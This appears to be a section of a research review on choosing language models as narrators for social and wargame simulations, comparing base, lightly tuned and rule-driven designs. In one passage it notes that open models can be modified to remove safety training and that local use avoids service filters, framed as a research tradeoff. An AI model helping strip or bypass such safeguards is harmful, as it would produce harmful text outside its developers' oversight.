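### Six alternatives to an ordinary assistant

A researcher who wants a narrator with less bias can change the model, change its instructions, or leave fewer decisions to it.

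| Narrator | Why it might soften less | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | It has had no training towards mild or agreeable answers | Invented conflict and poor instruction-following |
| Open-weight model with lighter tuning | It has had less training to avoid harmful output | Harmful text, and often lower ability |
| Model tuned to imitate people | It learns from human behaviour instead of an assistant's answers | Trouble with complicated instructions |
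| Model with post-training that preserves variety | It keeps outcomes that ordinary tuning makes rare | Varied outcomes may be no more accurate |
| Ordinary assistant told to narrate faithfully | The prompt asks for the right behaviour | Unpredictable effects of wording |
| Fixed rules, with a model to describe the results | The model no longer decides who succeeds | Fewer possible actions, and the designer's own bias |

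### Narrating with a base model

The evidence in favor of base models comes mainly from fiction writing. Li and colleagues cite West and Potts (2025), who found that base models do better than their post-trained versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output, such as creative writing. But unpredictable output isn't necessarily accurate. The OLMo base model wrote far too much conflict when it continued stories from *The New Yorker*.

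Whether a base narrator makes the cooperation score more accurate depends on how hostile the society is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a post-trained narrator softens 25% of hostile attempts and leaves cooperative ones unchanged, while a base narrator softens 5% of hostile attempts but turns 10% of cooperative ones hostile. If 40% of attempts are hostile, the post-trained narrator overstates cooperation by 10 percentage points and the base narrator understates it by 4. If 10% are hostile, the errors are 2.5 and 8.5 points respectively. With these rates, the base narrator is more accurate only when more than a quarter of attempts are hostile.

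Getting a base model to narrate takes some work, because it may continue past one event and write Marden's reply, the following morning and the trial. Researchers can show it several finished turns as a pattern to follow, but those examples will affect the outcome. If most thefts in the examples succeed, Ilse's probably will too.

In long simulations, the narrator must also stay consistent with what it has already established, which is difficult even for post-trained models. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested six of them on interactive stories based on 100 films. For most models, almost no runs reached the 100-turn limit. GPT-5.2 contradicted established facts least often, but still did so in 40% of interactions. A base narrator would probably do worse, and its mistakes could directly affect cooperation, for example if it lost track of Oxley's promise to return the grain.

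One way to avoid the rambling would be to use the base model only to estimate probabilities. The researcher would write two short continuations, one in which Ilse takes the ten sacks and one in which she turns back, and read off the probability that the base model assigns to each. Code would then choose between them at random, with

P(theft succeeds) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ is the probability of the first continuation and p₂ that of the second. If these were 0.003 and 0.001, the theft would succeed three times out of four. A post-trained model could write up the result. The weakness of this method is that the probabilities also depend on length and phrasing, so the researcher would have to average over several wordings of each outcome.

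A base model may also write abusive or graphic text. Even if this text is faithful to the scene, people may have to read and code thousands of such events, and researchers may not want to publish the log. Developers rarely offer the base versions of their strongest models, so a base narrator will often be weaker than the assistant it replaces.

### Lighter tuning, imitation and variety

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. This helps with reproducibility because researchers can keep the exact version, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. Running the model themselves also lets researchers avoid filters on a company's service. Among small open models, Hogan and Brennen got their best results from a version of Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned as a chatbot, and it runs on a gaming laptop.

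A researcher can't infer from open weights how much safety training a model has had or how it will behave. In Rivera's neutral scenario, the open-weight Llama-2-Chat was about as violent as the closed GPT-3.5. A researcher would have to measure each candidate's softening rate with the same scripted attempts.

Some people modify open models to weaken or remove their safety training. Rivera and colleagues warn that this seems easy and that the resulting model could behave like GPT-4-Base. For research on narrators, a modified model has an advantage over a base model because it may still follow instructions. Comparing it with the original would also come closer to isolating the effect of safety training, if the modification changed nothing else. Removing safety training would not necessarily restore conflict to the narration, because a preference for conventional prose may remain after the refusals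 are gone. The modified model would also produce harmful text on request, so a research group would have to restrict access to it.

In the customer-service tests, models tuned to imitate people had trouble with complicated instructions, and a narrator's instructions are usually longer than a customer's. Records of how people talk also contain little about the events a narrator has to decide, such as what happens to a granary. Transcripts of human game masters would be closer to the task, but a model trained on them would learn to keep players entertained as well as to resolve their actions.

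Post-training can preserve variety in a model's output. Li and colleagues cite Chung and colleagues (2025), who add a term for deviation to preference training so that the model learns to keep unusual answers. For a narrator, this could bring back outcomes that ordinary tuning has made rare, such as an unsolved theft. But Li and colleagues note that these methods measure variety in wording and do not specify which properties of a story are worth keeping. A narrator could learn many ways to describe Ilse losing her nerve and still never have her go through with her plan. To reduce softening, the training would have to preserve variety in how attempts turn out.

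### Asking for faithful narration

Changing the instructions is the easiest remedy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Hogan and Brennen got their moderator to include events that no player had caused, such as riots or terrorism, just by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt. Their hawks and doves also behaved differently, as instructed. But when Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath, the decisions did not change significantly.

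Differences in design may explain this. The hawks' and doves' personality descriptions included a goal and whether war was acceptable, and each leader had its own agent. In the other study, the labels described temperament, the president's orders stayed the same, and one model wrote the whole team. A narrator may likewise respond better to a concrete rule than to a request for grim realism.

Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. When Lamparth and colleagues included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, presumably because it gave more weight to protecting the ships. In the nuclear benchmark, sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Similarly,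 telling a narrator that its world is brutal could make it start adding brutality.

A more neutral instruction would describe the procedure. For example, the prompt could require every attempt to succeed unless something in the recorded state of the world prevents it, and require the narrator to name the obstacle. If Ilse fails, the narrator would have to name a guard or a lock, for instance. The narrator could still invent one, but a researcher could catch this by checking the recorded state. The rule would also make the world too easy for everyone, since people sometimes fail for no recorded reason. The researcher would therefore need to compare thefts with equally difficult repairs.

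### Rules that decide and a model that describes

Hogan and Brennen distinguish quantitative wargames, where players choose from set moves and rules determine the consequences, from qualitative ones, where players can propose anything and a moderator judges the result. Rivera and Payne used the quantitative kind, which gives a model biased towards peace little chance to cancel an attack.

Rules can be biased too. To represent accidents and miscommunication, Payne's software sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, but never with a milder one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident replaced the lesser option it had chosen. This rule made the games more violent than the players' choices alone would have, but it is much easier to find and switch off than a bias in a model's weights, because anyone can read about it in the description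 of the method and test the game without it.

Code also handles chance better than a language model. Rivera and colleagues set their narrator's temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most likely continuation almost every time. This helps keep summaries consistent, but if the model also decided outcomes, a theft that should succeed 60% of the time would nearly always succeed, and a slight bias towards mild outcomes could make it nearly always fail. Higher temperatures make results harder to repeat. In the nuclear benchmark, which used a temperature of 1 and shuffled the order of the options, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. A random number generator with a recorded starting value can give a 60% chance and still produce the same results when someone repeats the run.

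The main drawback of fixed rules is that they cover only what the designer thought of. A rule for theft may subtract ten sacks but have no way to record the buckle that gets Marden blamed. The model may also have to recognise that a rule applies. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, models often let risky actions succeed without calling for a dice roll, so the rule had no effect.

One compromise borrows from matrix games, a type of wargame that Hogan and Brennen mention as an earlier use of language models. In these games, the moderator lists reasons why a plan would or would not work. Code could turn that list into a probability and roll the dice. A conflict-averse narrator might still list five reasons for a theft to fail and only one for it to succeed, but a researcher could check each reason against the scene and remove any that are false, such as one that cites a guard who isn't there.
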